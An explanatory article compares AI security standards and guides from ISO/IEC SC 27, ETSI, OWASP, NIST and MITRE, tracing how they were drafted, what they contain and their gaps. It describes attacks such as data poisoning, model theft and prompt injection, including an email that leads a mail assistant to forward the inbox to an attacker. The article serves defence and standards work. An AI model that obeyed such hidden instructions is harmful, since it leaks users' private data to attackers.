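# AI security standards compared: ISO/IEC SC 27, ETSI, NIST, OWASP and MITRE

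## SC 27 and its AI security standard, ISO/IEC 27090

AI security standards and guides describe how an attacker can mislead an AI system, copy it or extract private data from it, and what the people who build and run such systems can do about that. Several bodies publish different kinds of these documents. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27 (SC 27) is the subcommittee for information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) shares with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its standard on attacks against AI, ISO/IEC 27090, gives guidance and sets no requirements, so nobody can claim conformity to it. OWASP, a non-profit community of software security practitioners, publishes ranked top-ten lists of risks and a free guide called the AI Exchange, and has contributed text to ISO. ETSI, a European standards organisation with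 roots in telecommunications, has issued EN 304 223, a set of baseline requirements whose numbered provisions an assessor can check one by one. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a taxonomy of attacks and defences, AI 100-2. MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a knowledge base of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems.

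The same attacks recur across these documents, sometimes under different names:

- Data poisoning is tampering with training data to damage or steer a model. A seller might flood a shopping site with fake reviews, so that a recommendation model learns from them to favour the seller's goods.
- Evasion is feeding a finished model an input designed to make it err. A few stickers on a stop sign can lead a car's camera system to read it as a speed limit.
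- Membership inference is working out, from a model's responses, whether a particular record was in its training data. If a clinic trained the model on its HIV patients, knowing that someone's record was there reveals the diagnosis.
- Model inversion is reconstructing training data, or something close to it, from a model's outputs. An attacker can adjust an image until a face recognition system is confident that it shows a named person, and end up with a likeness.
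- Model theft is copying a model without permission, either by taking its files or by sending it a great many queries and training an imitation on the answers.
- Prompt injection is input that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker can type them in directly or hide them in something the model will read, such as an email that tells an assistant to forward the whole inbox.

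iTeh's *prEN 18282*, a catalogue entry for a draft European standard, distinguishes data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with a ready-made component that the developer then trains further.

### How SC 27 makes a standard

JTC 1, the joint technical committee of ISO and IEC for information technology, set up SC 27 in 1990. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1, SC 27 took over the cryptography work of an older subcommittee and gained a new working group on criteria for evaluating security. Today Working Group 1 covers information security management, Working Group 2 cryptography, Working Group 3 the evaluation and testing of products, Working Group 4 security controls and services, and Working Group 5 identity management and privacy. SC 27 has no separate working group for AI, so its AI projects are divided among three of these groups.

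SC 27's members are countries, each represented by a national body, such as DIN in Germany or BSI in Britain, which appoints experts to the working groups and casts the country's vote. The experts write the standards under an editor and co-editors whom the full committee approves by name and country. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27's *Resolutions 39th SC27 Plenary Apr 2024* (2024) illustrate the committee's routine work. Most of the decisions concern editors, titles and target dates, and nearly all were unanimous.

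A subject often begins as a preliminary work item, a study with no promised result. To turn it into a project, SC 27 puts a proposal to the national bodies for a ballot. Two proposals of April 2024 had eight-week ballots. The experts then write one or more working drafts. The national bodies comment on the committee draft that follows, then vote on the Draft International Standard (DIS). The Final Draft International Standard (FDIS) is the last text before ISO publishes the standard.

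SC 27 puts each project on a track of 18, 24 or 36 months. The revision of ISO/IEC 27003, approved at the April 2024 plenary, is on the longest track, with a first working draft scheduled for July 2024, a committee draft for May 2025, a DIS for May 2026 and publication for May 2027. Such dates slip fairly often. The committee can extend a project by nine months, and ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27's *Resolutions 40th SC27 Plenary Oct2024* (2024) grant this extension to four projects in Working Group 1 alone. The reasons range from further technical work to discussions with ISO's editor about a title.

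Outsiders see little of this until the DIS. Working drafts and committee drafts circulate among the national bodies' experts and the liaisons, which are outside organisations that SC 27 has formally admitted to contribute without a vote. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's *Liaison Statement* (2026) describes the two ways to take part. Addressed to the Common Criteria Users Forum, an association of people who work with SC 27's product evaluation standards, it invites the forum's members to contribute through their national bodies or through the liaison channel. The forum could also obtain the relevant drafts through that channel.

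The AI security standard opened to public comment at the DIS stage. DIN Media's *ISO/IEC DIS 27090:2025-04* (2025) offered the 46-page draft as a download for €76.70, and DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 27090* (2025) gave the German public until 9 July 2025 to comment. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026) explains that the public can also send BSI comments through an online form or by emailing a template. People with no committee seat could therefore influence the text, but only after experts had worked on it for some three years, and the national body would then decide which comments to pass on.

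DIN's *ISO/IEC FDIS 27090* (2026) listed the final draft in June 2026 at €233.60 and up, about three times the price of the DIS. The published edition may cost less from ISO's own shop, which charges 135 Swiss francs for ISO/IEC TS 27103:2026 (ISO, 2026) and 67 francs for ISO/IEC 27000:2026 (ISO, 2026), two other SC 27 documents. SC 27's documents are sold by default, though the committee can ask for exceptions. In April 2024 it asked for two privacy documents to be made free. One of them, the privacy framework ISO/IEC 29100, had been free before, and the committee wanted "urgent" action to restore free access.

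### From 2022 to October 2026

Working Group 4 started on ISO/IEC 27090 in 2022, according to *ISO/IEC 27090*, a page by IsecT Limited, an information security firm that closely follows and comments on SC 27's work. Genorma's *ISO/IEC CD 27090* records that the ballot on the committee draft closed on 21 March 2024. The plenary a month later took no decisions on the project because Working Group 4 had not yet met. The draft international standard (DIS) followed in April 2025, and *ISO/IEC DIS 27090*, in the catalogue of the Serbian national body, ISS, gives 10 July as the closing date for the enquiry. ISS's *ISO/IEC FDIS 27090* dates the final draft's registration to 12 March 2026. ISO published the standard on 14 October 2026, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026), and BSI has adopted it as a British standard.

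Development took about four years, more than half of it after the committee draft. The DIS enquiry closed fifteen months before publication.

The scope of the committee draft of ISO/IEC 27090 covered "security threats and failures" in AI systems. The DIS kept that wording, as ANSI's *ISO/IEC DIS 27090:2025* (2025) shows, although its English title mentioned only threats. By September 2025 the editors had replaced "failures" with "compromises" in the scope and limited it to threats and compromises "specific to" AI systems. They also added "compromises" to the title.

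The new wording describes a narrower document, because a compromise, in security usage, normally means that somebody has breached the system, while a failure can happen without an attacker. It is probably also more accurate, since the drafts had concentrated on attacks from the outset. The change also removed an ambiguity. IsecT had asked in *ISO/IEC 27090*, its 2025 commentary on the draft, whether "security failures" meant vulnerabilities, failed controls, incidents or something else.

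The other change, which was cosmetic, cut "Guidance for" from the start of the title, which had begun with "Guidance for addressing" until at least March 2026. ISO's abstract still describes the contents as guidance, so the document has not become a set of requirements. In June 2026, DIN's German title reflected neither change and still included the German words for "guide" and "failures".

### What the standard contains

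Clause 5, the first substantive clause, covers how information security applies to AI. Its opening sentence places attacks "throughout the AI system life cycle", from data collection to the system's retirement. Clause 6 describes the types of compromise, and clause 7 covers mitigations and how they interact with the threats and with one another. These interactions matter because a single measure often affects several attacks. For example, a service that returns only an answer, without the model's confidence score, gives less information to attackers attempting membership inference or trying to copy the model, but it also withholds information that honest users might want.

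Three annexes follow. Annex A maps attacks to stages of the life cycle and to the assets that need protecting, such as training data or the model. A company that only buys finished models could use such a mapping to find the attacks that apply when a model is in use. Annex B covers AI-specific versions of conventional attacks. Annex C covers federated machine learning, in which many devices or organisations train a shared model by sending in updates while keeping their data to themselves. This protects the data, but it also lets any dishonest participant send in a poisoned update.

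IsecT counts at least a dozen threats in the standard, each with about a page of advice. Each entry describes the threat, then the possible consequences of an attack, then ways to detect and mitigate it. A page is enough to tell a security manager what model inversion is and what sort of measure helps, but it is unlikely to be enough for an engineer who has to build the defence, who will need the references more.

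IsecT lists data and model poisoning, evasion, membership inference, model inversion, model stealing, prompt injection and "output injection" as example threats. Its 2025 description of the draft did not mention the last two. Working Group 4 may have added them late, which would be striking for a project that ran throughout the rise of chatbots. But both lists were only examples, so IsecT could just as well have left the two threats out of its earlier summary.

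ISO/IEC 27090's account of what attacks can do to an organisation uses concepts from ISO/IEC 22989, which defines AI terms, and ISO/IEC 5338, which covers the AI system life cycle. Its advice on detection and mitigation uses concepts from ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard for AI, and ISO/IEC 38507, which covers how an organisation's leadership should govern its use of AI. According to ISO's abstract, established cybersecurity practices remain essential. The standard is therefore an addition to an ordinary security programme, which an organisation should have in place first.

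IsecT's *AI security standard at FDIS* (2026) reports that the standard's bibliography has more than a hundred references to standards, academic studies and guidance, from ISO and elsewhere. BSI's *Draft ISO/IEC 27090 Cybersecurity* (2025) has tabs for a preview and for references, but its open page does not list the references, and neither do the catalogue entries of DIN and ISS. A reader without a copy therefore cannot confirm whether the published text cites OWASP, ETSI, NIST or MITRE. Even if it does, entries in a bibliography of this kind are informative references, useful as further reading but not needed to apply the standard.

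### The privacy companion and newer projects

Membership inference and model inversion threaten people's privacy as much as a company's system, and SC 27 has a second project, ISO/IEC 27091, on privacy protection in AI. Working Group 5 began it on 3 February 2023, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 27091* (2025). Its editor comes from the United States and its two co-editors from South Korea and France. The plan of April 2024 called for a DIS by May 2025 and publication by May 2026. The DIS came out in December 2025, and national bodies had until 25 February 2026 to vote, according to IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27091 AI privacy DIS* (2025). They approved it, and the latest step recorded in ISS's *ISO/IEC FDIS 27091* is the registration of the final draft on 13 July 2026.

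IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27091* outlines the three main clauses that 27091 had at the DIS stage. The first adapts the usual cycle of identifying, analysing, evaluating and treating risks to cover privacy in AI systems. The second covers attacks on models, including membership inference, extraction of training data, model inversion and poisoning, and gives general advice such as limiting access, replacing names with pseudonyms, and filtering the model's inputs and outputs. The third covers building in privacy throughout the life cycle. The draft refers to 27090 for wider security management, so an organisation that handles personal data will need both. IsecT found the draft's perspective "rather academic and constrained" but thought it useful for people who design such systems.

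The newer AI work is in Working Group 3, and it could lead to something that 27090 does not offer: a way for a laboratory to test an AI product and certify the result. The group looks after ISO/IEC 15408, known as the Common Criteria, by which laboratories evaluate the security of IT products, and ISO/IEC 18045, the method that they follow. In April 2024 SC 27 registered a preliminary work item, PWI 25240, on how far these apply to AI. Two projects have come out of it:

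- ISO/IEC 26160 will add AI-specific notes to the existing evaluation requirements and consider a new class of security functions for AI. ISO lists it as a registered project, at the earliest stage of drafting. In March 2026 Working Group 3 asked the editors for a first working draft, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's *Nuremberg WG3 Recommendation* (2026).
- ISO/IEC 25959 will define a table for rating how hard an attack on deep-learning image recognition is to carry out, for uses such as face recognition, self-driving and video surveillance. It was a working draft in March 2026, and the group was still collecting attack scenarios from experts.

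The same group is also studying whether the Common Criteria's idea of a product, something a customer installs on its own premises, fits cloud services and AI. Work on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence, has so far come to SC 27 mainly from outside the committee. On 30 July 2026, the security study group of the International Telecommunication Union's standards arm sent SC 27 and its sister committee on AI a statement about its programme on agent security, *LS on the SG17 Agentic AI security and trust standardization programme* (2026).

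### Too narrow and too slow?

The most detailed public criticism of 27090 comes from IsecT. In June 2026, while the final draft awaited publication, IsecT's *AI security standard 27090* argued that the standard would cover deliberate, malicious attacks and little else. It said the draft paid little attention to design flaws, bugs, power failures, insiders in the organisations that develop or use AI, or harm to anyone other than the system's owner. IsecT cited an MIT study in which more than 200 experts had assessed severe AI risks, and said the standard explicitly covered none of them. It also objected that the standard omitted the use of AI by criminals and defenders. After publication, IsecT updated its page on the standard and kept most of these objections.

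A document about threats specific to AI systems can reasonably leave power failures to the general security standards, and fraudsters' misuse of chatbots is a different subject from protecting a chatbot. The point about insiders is stronger. An employee with access to the training data is about as well placed as anyone to poison it, and a reader who pictures only outside attackers may overlook that risk. Many of the same controls, such as checking where data came from, would work against both insiders and outsiders, but organizations have to think of applying them to their own staff. The draft of 27091 lists insider risk among its threats, which suggests that SC 27's experts did not consider the topic out of scope.

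The largest omission in ISO/IEC 27090 is harm to third parties. When an attacker manipulates a system that screens loan applications, the applicants suffer as well as the bank. The standard is written from the perspective of organisations that develop or use AI, and an organisation could follow it fully and still rank threats by the damage to itself.

IsecT also objects to the weight the standard puts on detecting threats, as though controls could only work against attacks that someone has noticed. Only active responses, such as shutting off an account, depend on detection. A passive control, such as a limit on the number of queries, slows down model theft even when nobody has noticed the attack.

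The dates support the complaint about speed. The project began in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and took about a year longer than the longest of SC 27's tracks, though that start date may include preliminary study that the tracks do not count. IsecT concedes that it is "extremely difficult to standardise anything" in a field where risks and controls change daily, while an ISO standard takes three years or more to prepare and agree. It adds that ISO tends to improve its standards once they exist, but those improvements follow the same timetables. If SC 27 opened a full revision now on a 36-month track, the second edition would appear in late 2029. An amendment could be quicker, since SC 27 has put at least one, to a digital signature standard, on a 24-month track.

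## OWASP's top-ten lists and the text it gave to ISO

OWASP gives its AI security documents away and revises them faster than SC 27 can revise a standard. Readers easily confuse the four main ones, three of which are top-ten lists:

- The Machine Learning Security Top Ten covers attacks on machine learning in general, such as data poisoning and model theft. OWASP's own project page lists it as a draft, version 0.3. The guide to OWASP's AI projects in OWASP's *AI Security Overview* omits it.
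- The Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks the risks of software built on large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots. Its third edition came out in August 2026.
- The Top 10 for Agentic Applications covers agents. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* dates the first edition to 9 December 2025 and names goal hijacking, tool misuse and memory poisoning among its risks.
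- The AI Exchange is a continually edited guide to threats and controls for every kind of AI. It is the source of the text that OWASP gave to ISO.

OWASP's GenAI Security Project produces the LLM and agentic lists, and a separate team runs the AI Exchange. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that the 2026 LLM list is the first to distinguish the scopes of the two lists. The LLM list applies when the model is a component of an application, and the agentic list applies when the model acts on its own. For example, a model that drafts replies for a support team to send is a component, but it becomes an actor if the company gives it a memory and lets it issue refunds. Many products fall between the two, and OWASP advises their makers to read both lists.

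### The 2026 list for language models

OWASP (2026) dates the new LLM list to 3 August 2026. But on 12 August, Eric (2026) noted in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, a post on the Taiwanese site iThome, that OWASP's main page for the list still showed the 2025 edition as the latest.

| 2026 rank | Risk | 2025 rank | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Input makes the model behave in ways the developer did not intend |
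| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | Confidential data reaches people who should not have it |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | The model has more tools, permissions or independence than its task needs |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | A third party supplies a corrupted model, dataset or add-on |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Somebody tampers with data or a model to change its behaviour |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Uncontrolled use runs up costs, disrupts the service or lets someone copy the model |
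| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | People or programs act on a plausible wrong answer |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7, as "system prompt leakage" | Outsiders extract instructions and other material that the application feeds to the model out of users' sight |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Flaws in the search that picks documents for the model let attackers plant or read content |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Another program runs or displays the model's output without checking it |

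All ten categories from 2025 remain, but eight changed rank. Unbounded consumption rose the most. An attacker can send a cheap request that triggers a long and expensive computation, so limiting the number of requests no longer protects the budget, and OWASP now recommends spending caps as well. Improper output handling fell five places even though OWASP widened its scope. Ranks are relative, so the fall does not mean the problem has become less serious.

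The project put new attacks into existing categories. Instructions hidden in images or audio, for example, went into prompt injection. Broad categories make some attacks hard to find. Model theft had its own entry in 2023 (Respan, 2026) but is now part of unbounded consumption. Readers familiar with ISO/IEC 27090, which treats model theft as a separate threat, would be unlikely to look for it there. The reordering also changed the identifiers. "LLM06" meant excessive agency in the 2025 edition and now means unbounded consumption, so a contract or test report that cites the number without the year is ambiguous.

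### Votes and incidents

OWASP ranked the risks in earlier editions by practitioners' votes alone. For 2026 the project also collected incident records, to see whether the risks that worried people were the ones that caused trouble. OWASP (2026) mentions only "thousands" of records in its press release, but Invicti and others report a figure of 7,714 from the list itself. The records came from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Steve Wilson, the project's founder and co-chair, told ReversingLabs that the project built classifiers to read the records and found that 6,639 had enough detail to sort.

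The vote makes up three quarters of the final ranking and the incident data one quarter. The project's leaders kept most of the weight on the vote because the list is a consensus product, and they did not want one noisy year of data to overturn it. The incident data can still move an entry a few places when the two differ widely.

Practitioners voted prompt injection first, but on incident counts alone it would have dropped out of the top ten. The weights do not fully explain how it stayed at number one. If OWASP had averaged ranks, first place in the vote and eleventh among incidents would give 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, and any entry that came second or third in both would have beaten it. Sensitive information disclosure, on which the vote and the incidents agreed, looks like such an entry. OWASP probably combined scores rather than ranks, so that a wide lead in the vote could offset a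 low incident count.

OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This is plausible but hard to test, and the same argument could be used to explain away contrary evidence about any popular entry.

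How people record incidents may matter as much. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes an assistant that summarises a user's mail and can also send messages. A malicious email tricks the assistant into searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding what it finds to the attacker. Someone recording this attack could file it under prompt injection, excessive agency or sensitive information disclosure. If each incident is counted under only one category, the record will understate prompt injection regardless of how well teams defend against it.

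The best reason for keeping prompt injection first is that an LLM receives its developer's instructions, the user's question and any retrieved documents as a single stream of text. A database can tell a command from a value that a user typed in, which is how programmers learned to stop SQL injection, an older attack. Jason Soroko of the security firm Sectigo told ReversingLabs that, because LLMs lack this separation, every defence "lowers probability without reaching zero". Wilson used to think that careful developers could largely avoid prompt injection, as they can SQL injection, but now considers it unavoidable.

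The 2026 list therefore advises developers to assume that an attacker will fool the model and to limit the consequences. The owner of the mail assistant could give it a tool that only reads messages, log it in with read-only permission, or have a person press "send" on every draft. Each measure would block the theft even if the model obeyed the malicious email.

Larry Maccherone, the founder of the software company Lumenize, objects that such limits also stop an AI system from finding and repairing its own security gaps. He would rather give agents better feedback, so that they notice failures quickly and adapt. That could well reduce repeated failures, but it does less to prevent the first one, and some failures can't be undone, such as an agent forwarding an inbox to a stranger.

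Misinformation, by contrast, ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident record. Voters may have ranked it low because security specialists tend to think about attackers, and a model can give a harmful wrong answer without one. SC 27's experts took a similar view when they dropped "failures" from the scope of ISO/IEC 27090. The incident data suggest that the narrower scope excludes much of the damage, particularly now that other programs act on a model's answers before a person has read them.

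### Mappings without ISO

An appendix to the LLM list maps each of the ten risks to nine other frameworks, with fixed version numbers. By Invicti's account they are:

- from MITRE, ATLAS, the ATT&CK knowledge base of attacks on conventional IT, and the CWE catalogue of software weaknesses
- from NIST, the AI Risk Management Framework and AI 600-1, its companion for generative AI
- from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, the AI Controls Matrix
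- from OWASP itself, the agentic list, a guide to data security in generative AI, and a system for scoring the severity of AI vulnerabilities

The mappings include no ISO/IEC standard, and Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* lists none either. Timing explains part of this, since ISO published 27090 ten weeks after the list. But ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard for AI, was already available. Price may also have contributed, because volunteers can map a free document more easily than one they each have to buy. NIST's taxonomy AI 100-2 and ETSI's EN 304 223 are also missing, although both are free.

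More surprisingly, the nine do not include the AI Exchange, the OWASP guide that contributed text to the ISO standard, so a company that starts from OWASP's best-known AI list will find no mapping to it. OWASP has since announced a separate mapping between its generative AI guidance and established frameworks, which could fill some of these gaps.

### How the AI Exchange works

Rob van der Veer, a software security specialist, started the Exchange in October 2022 as the "AI security and privacy guide" and renamed it a year later. His employer, the consultancy Software Improvement Group, donated the first framework of threats and controls, according to OWASP's *Connect with us*. More than 70 authors screened by the project now write the text, and anyone can suggest changes on GitHub. OWASP's *AI Exchange* gave its length as 383 pages in November 2026, up from "over 200" a year earlier. That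 pace is a strength in a fast-moving field, but an auditor who needs a fixed text to check against is better served by a dated edition.

The Exchange groups threats by attack surface, the point where an attacker can reach the system. Some attacks happen during development, when the developer collects data and trains the model. Others work through ordinary use, by sending the model inputs and studying its answers. The rest target the running system in other ways, such as breaking into the server that hosts it.

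Model theft appears in all three groups. Secure storage protects the model's files on the developer's machines and in the live system, but it does not stop a thief who imitates the model by querying it, so the owner also has to limit queries or watch for unusual patterns of use. The groups also help an organisation that only rents access to a model see that its supplier has to deal with most of the development-time threats. Annex A of ISO/IEC 27090 similarly maps attacks to stages of the life cycle.

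OWASP restricts the Exchange to threats against AI-specific assets, such as training data and model parameters, and tells readers to treat it as an extension of their existing security programme. SC 27 gave its standard much the same scope.

OWASP releases the Exchange under CC0, a legal tool by which authors give up their copyright, so anyone can copy, change and sell the text without naming the source. The LLM list has a stricter licence, CC BY-SA 4.0, which requires people who adapt the text to credit OWASP and release the result on the same terms. ISO sells its standards under its own copyright and could hardly have accepted that condition, which CC0 does not impose. OWASP's *AI Exchange Charter* gives the project's purpose as "NOT to set a standard, but to drive standards", and its roadmap includes feeding version 1.0 into ISO/IEC 27090.

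### How OWASP got its seat

Van der Veer belongs to the working groups for ISO/IEC 27090 and for 27091, its companion standard on privacy. He was also lead author of ISO/IEC 5338, the life cycle standard whose concepts 27090 partly uses. He represented the Netherlands in a working group of CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations preparing a security standard for the EU AI Act. That group worked with ISO on 27090.

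In May 2024 van der Veer (2024), in *CEN/CENELEC Liaison summary*, told OWASP's board that its part in both standards had until then "depended completely" on him. Some people in the European committees had also asked about OWASP's status, and did not always take OWASP seriously because it was not an official standards body. They saw the Exchange as the work of "Rob and his team".

A formal liaison was meant to solve both problems. OWASP applied to CEN and CENELEC in January 2024, and the member countries approved the request after a six-week vote. For about $700 a year per working group, OWASP could read the group's documents, contribute text and attend meetings. Colleagues could now stand in for van der Veer, and OWASP could submit the text as a recognised organisation. He also told the board that the role would be good for OWASP's "brand exposure". In July, when the board wanted a project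 to coordinate its ties with standards bodies, van der Veer asked to be left out so he could concentrate on the technical work, and suggested two other people.

OWASP also has a liaison with ISO. The only one ISO lists is in category C, with Working Group 4 of SC 27, which wrote 27090. Category C is for organisations that contribute technical material to a single working group and take an active part in it. OWASP can therefore propose text to the editors of 27090 and argue for it, but it has no vote. Working Group 5 is responsible for the privacy standard, and OWASP has no liaison there, so any text from the Exchange probably reached that project through van der Veer's own membership.

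### The 70-page claim

In *OWASP's role in standardization*, van der Veer (2025) told the board in February that OWASP had succeeded in contributing the Exchange's framework to ISO/IEC 27090. He proposed a publicity campaign about practical standards not made in an "ivory tower". By August, OWASP was reporting that it had contributed 70 pages to 27090 and another 50 to the European standard.

The draft of 27090 that went out for public comment in April 2025 had 46 pages, including its annexes and a long bibliography, so the figure of 70 pages for OWASP's contribution makes sense only as a count of what it submitted, perhaps over several drafts. The editors must have cut or condensed much of it. The difference in detail also suggests this, since ISO/IEC 27090 has about a page on each threat, whereas the OWASP PDF of the Exchange from August 2025 has about 13 pages on evasion alone. OWASP's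 page counts are also rather imprecise. The same PDF describes the Exchange as "over 200 pages" long, but its last listed section begins on page 141.

Submitted pages can strongly influence a standard even if most of their wording is cut. An editor who condenses 13 pages to one may keep the definitions, structure and choice of controls, which probably influence readers more than the wording does. OWASP's newer claim, that the Exchange "shaped" the standard, is vaguer and easier to believe. ISO's liaison record confirms that OWASP had a way to contribute, but the evidence for how much it contributed comes from OWASP and van der Veer, who both benefit from a large figure.

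CC0 makes the claim harder to check because ISO could use even large amounts of the Exchange's text without citing it. Someone with a copy of 27090 could compare it with older versions of the Exchange on GitHub. Close matches would show that the two share material, but not always who wrote it first. Some of the ideas may have come from SC 27, since Van der Veer sat in both groups and OWASP says it aligns the Exchange with international standards.

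## ETSI's Securing AI committee and the EN 304 223 baseline

ETSI developed its AI security standard, EN 304 223, from a complete UK government code of practice, whereas SC 27's editors worked OWASP's material into their own draft. EN 304 223 is 16 pages long and free to download.

ETSI's work on AI security began in an industry specification group, where companies write technical reports and specifications. ETSI later moved the work to a technical committee, Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI), which can also draft European Standards. The committee first met in December 2023, according to its chair, Scott Cadzow, in *Polish presidency AI workshop*. It took over the older group's work programme, and its projects have since included the security of AI in telecom networks and the explainability of AI systems.

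### From a UK code to a European Standard

In 2024 the UK government consulted on a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI. *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, an article by the British technology trade association techUK, traces EN 304 223 to that code and to earlier guidelines from the British and US cybersecurity agencies. ETSI first issued the material in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223, which needed only the approval of ETSI's own members. A European Standard (EN) carries more weight because national bodies vote on it and must then adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

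The national vote on ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) ran from 8 September to 8 December 2025, according to the standard's history page. ETSI adopted the standard on the day the vote closed. Public comment took place within the same three months. In Slovenia, for example, the enquiry on the draft ended on 30 November. National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard, and Estonia and Slovenia did so within about a month of the vote.

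The committee went from its first meeting to a European Standard in two years, about half the time that ISO/IEC 27090 took. The standard followed the specification by less than eight months. SC 27's experts had to agree on which threats to cover and how to describe them before the public could comment, whereas ETSI's national bodies received rules that the UK had already put through a consultation. The national bodies seem to have changed very little. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* counted 13 principles and 72 trackable items in the April specification, and the European Standard has 13 principles and 72 provisions.

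Some drafting errors remained after the vote. The definition of end-users still mentions "the voluntary Code", and a provision on checking data cites clause 5.2.2 for rules on open source, but that clause contains none. These errors are harmless, but they suggest that few people read the draft line by line. Anyone who wanted to change the substance had a better chance in the 2024 consultation, which was run by the UK, a country outside the EU. According to techUK, the UK now intends to align its own code with the European Standard.

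ETSI's *A world first* (2026) describes EN 304 223 as the first global standard to set minimum security requirements across the AI life cycle. Calling it the first is defensible, since ISO/IEC 27090 came out ten months later and sets no requirements, but calling it global is an exaggeration, because only European national bodies have to adopt EN 304 223.

### Five phases and 72 provisions

The standard divides its principles among five phases of an AI system's life. Each principle contains numbered provisions, in which "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation.

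| Phase | Principles | Provisions | Provisions with a "shall" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1–4: staff awareness, design for security, risk management, human responsibility | 26 | 18 |
| Secure development | 5–9: assets, infrastructure, supply chain, documentation, testing | 31 | 22 |
| Secure deployment | 10: communication with users and affected entities | 5 | 4 |
| Secure maintenance | 11–12: updates, monitoring | 8 | 3 |
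| Secure end of life | 13: disposal of data and models | 2 | 2 |

Maintenance has the fewest requirements for its size. For example, the organisation running a system must log what the system and its users do, but the standard only recommends analysing the logs for signs of an attack, so an organisation that never checks its logs could still conform.

The standard also assigns responsibilities to five stakeholder groups. If a bank buys a model to screen loan applications, the company that made the model is a developer and the bank is a system operator. The bank also becomes a developer if it adapts the model. Whoever controls data permissions and integrity is a data custodian, and the loan officers are end-users.

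The applicants seem to belong to the fifth group, affected entities, who need not interact with the system at all. ETSI's definition describes this group as "not directly affected" by AI systems, which, taken literally, would exclude an applicant whom the bank turned down. ISO/IEC 27090 mostly leaves out harm to third parties. ETSI at least names them as a group, but only one provision mentions them, and it recommends that developers and operators support them during and after a security incident.

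### How a requirement differs from guidance

Provision 5.1.3-1 covers threat modelling, which means working out in advance who might attack a system and how. Under it, developers and system operators "shall analyse threats and manage security risks to their systems". For example, an assessor can ask a clinic that has trained a model on its patients' records to show its analysis, and the clinic fails the provision if it has none. ISO/IEC 27090 has no such test, and the clinic can choose how much of its advice on model inversion to follow.

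The provision also names data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference, but only as attacks that threat modelling "should" address. A clinic that considered only stolen laptops would be ignoring this recommendation but could still claim to meet the requirement. The two documents therefore work better together, since ETSI's standard requires the clinic to produce an analysis and ISO/IEC 27090 can help it decide what to include.

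Provision 5.2.4-1.2 is easier to check. Developers who make model components available to others must release cryptographic hashes for them. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the hash. A hospital that downloads a model can compute the hash of its copy and compare it with the one the developer published. If somebody has replaced the file on the download site with one that has a hidden flaw, the hashes won't match.

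An assessor can quickly check whether the developer has published the model's hashes, but they offer limited protection. An attacker who controls the page listing a hash can replace it along with the model, and a hash doesn't help if an attacker poisoned the model before the developer computed the hash.

The standard relies on records to deal with poisoning during training. Its drafters expected developers to discover poisoned data after training, "if at all". Developers must therefore document where their public training data came from and how they obtained it, and should note the web address and collection time for each source. If a website later reports that someone tampered with its pages for a week in March, the developer can check whether it copied them that week.

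The standard mentions prompt injection only once, in its introduction. But provision 5.1.2-6 requires developers and operators to give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems, which is probably the best defence against prompt injection. The mail assistant in OWASP's entry on excessive agency would not meet this requirement. OWASP only advises such limits, while a customer can write ETSI's provision into a contract.

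Some "shall" provisions are harder to apply. Provision 5.1.2-2 requires developers and operators to design systems that "withstand" adversarial attacks, but no developer of a language model can promise that for prompt injection. Under another provision, operators choose their controls partly by cost and by "their corporate risk tolerance", so two companies with the same system could choose very different controls and both conform.

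Assessors will need help with such wording, which two companion documents are meant to provide. TR 104 128 is a guide with implementation examples and advice for different types of system, including those built on open-source models, to which some provisions for developers apply less well. TS 104 216 covers conformity assessment, or how to evaluate a system against the provisions. It was still in development in January 2026, according to techUK, so ETSI published its requirements before it had an agreed method for checking them.

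ETSI has also planned a report on generative AI, TR 104 159. Security World Market's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI* lists deepfakes, misinformation and copyright among the report's subjects, several of which go well beyond attacks on AI systems.

### What the standard cites

EN 304 223 lists 25 references, all informative. Most principles begin with a list of the relevant ones. The OWASP AI Exchange appears under 10 of the 13 principles, more than any other source. Guidelines by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and a framework from the World Economic Forum and IBM each appear under seven. MITRE ATLAS appears under five. NIST AI 100-2 and ISO/IEC 27001, SC 27's standard for information security management, appear only under the principle on evaluating threats and managing risks.

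These counts partly reflect how much ground each source covers. The AI Exchange covers nearly every subject in the standard, while NIST's taxonomy fits best under threats. The references also apply to whole principles, so a reader cannot tell which passage, if any, of a guide several hundred pages long informed a given provision. OWASP can fairly say that ETSI recommends the Exchange more widely than any other source, but the count does not show that the Exchange shaped the requirements.

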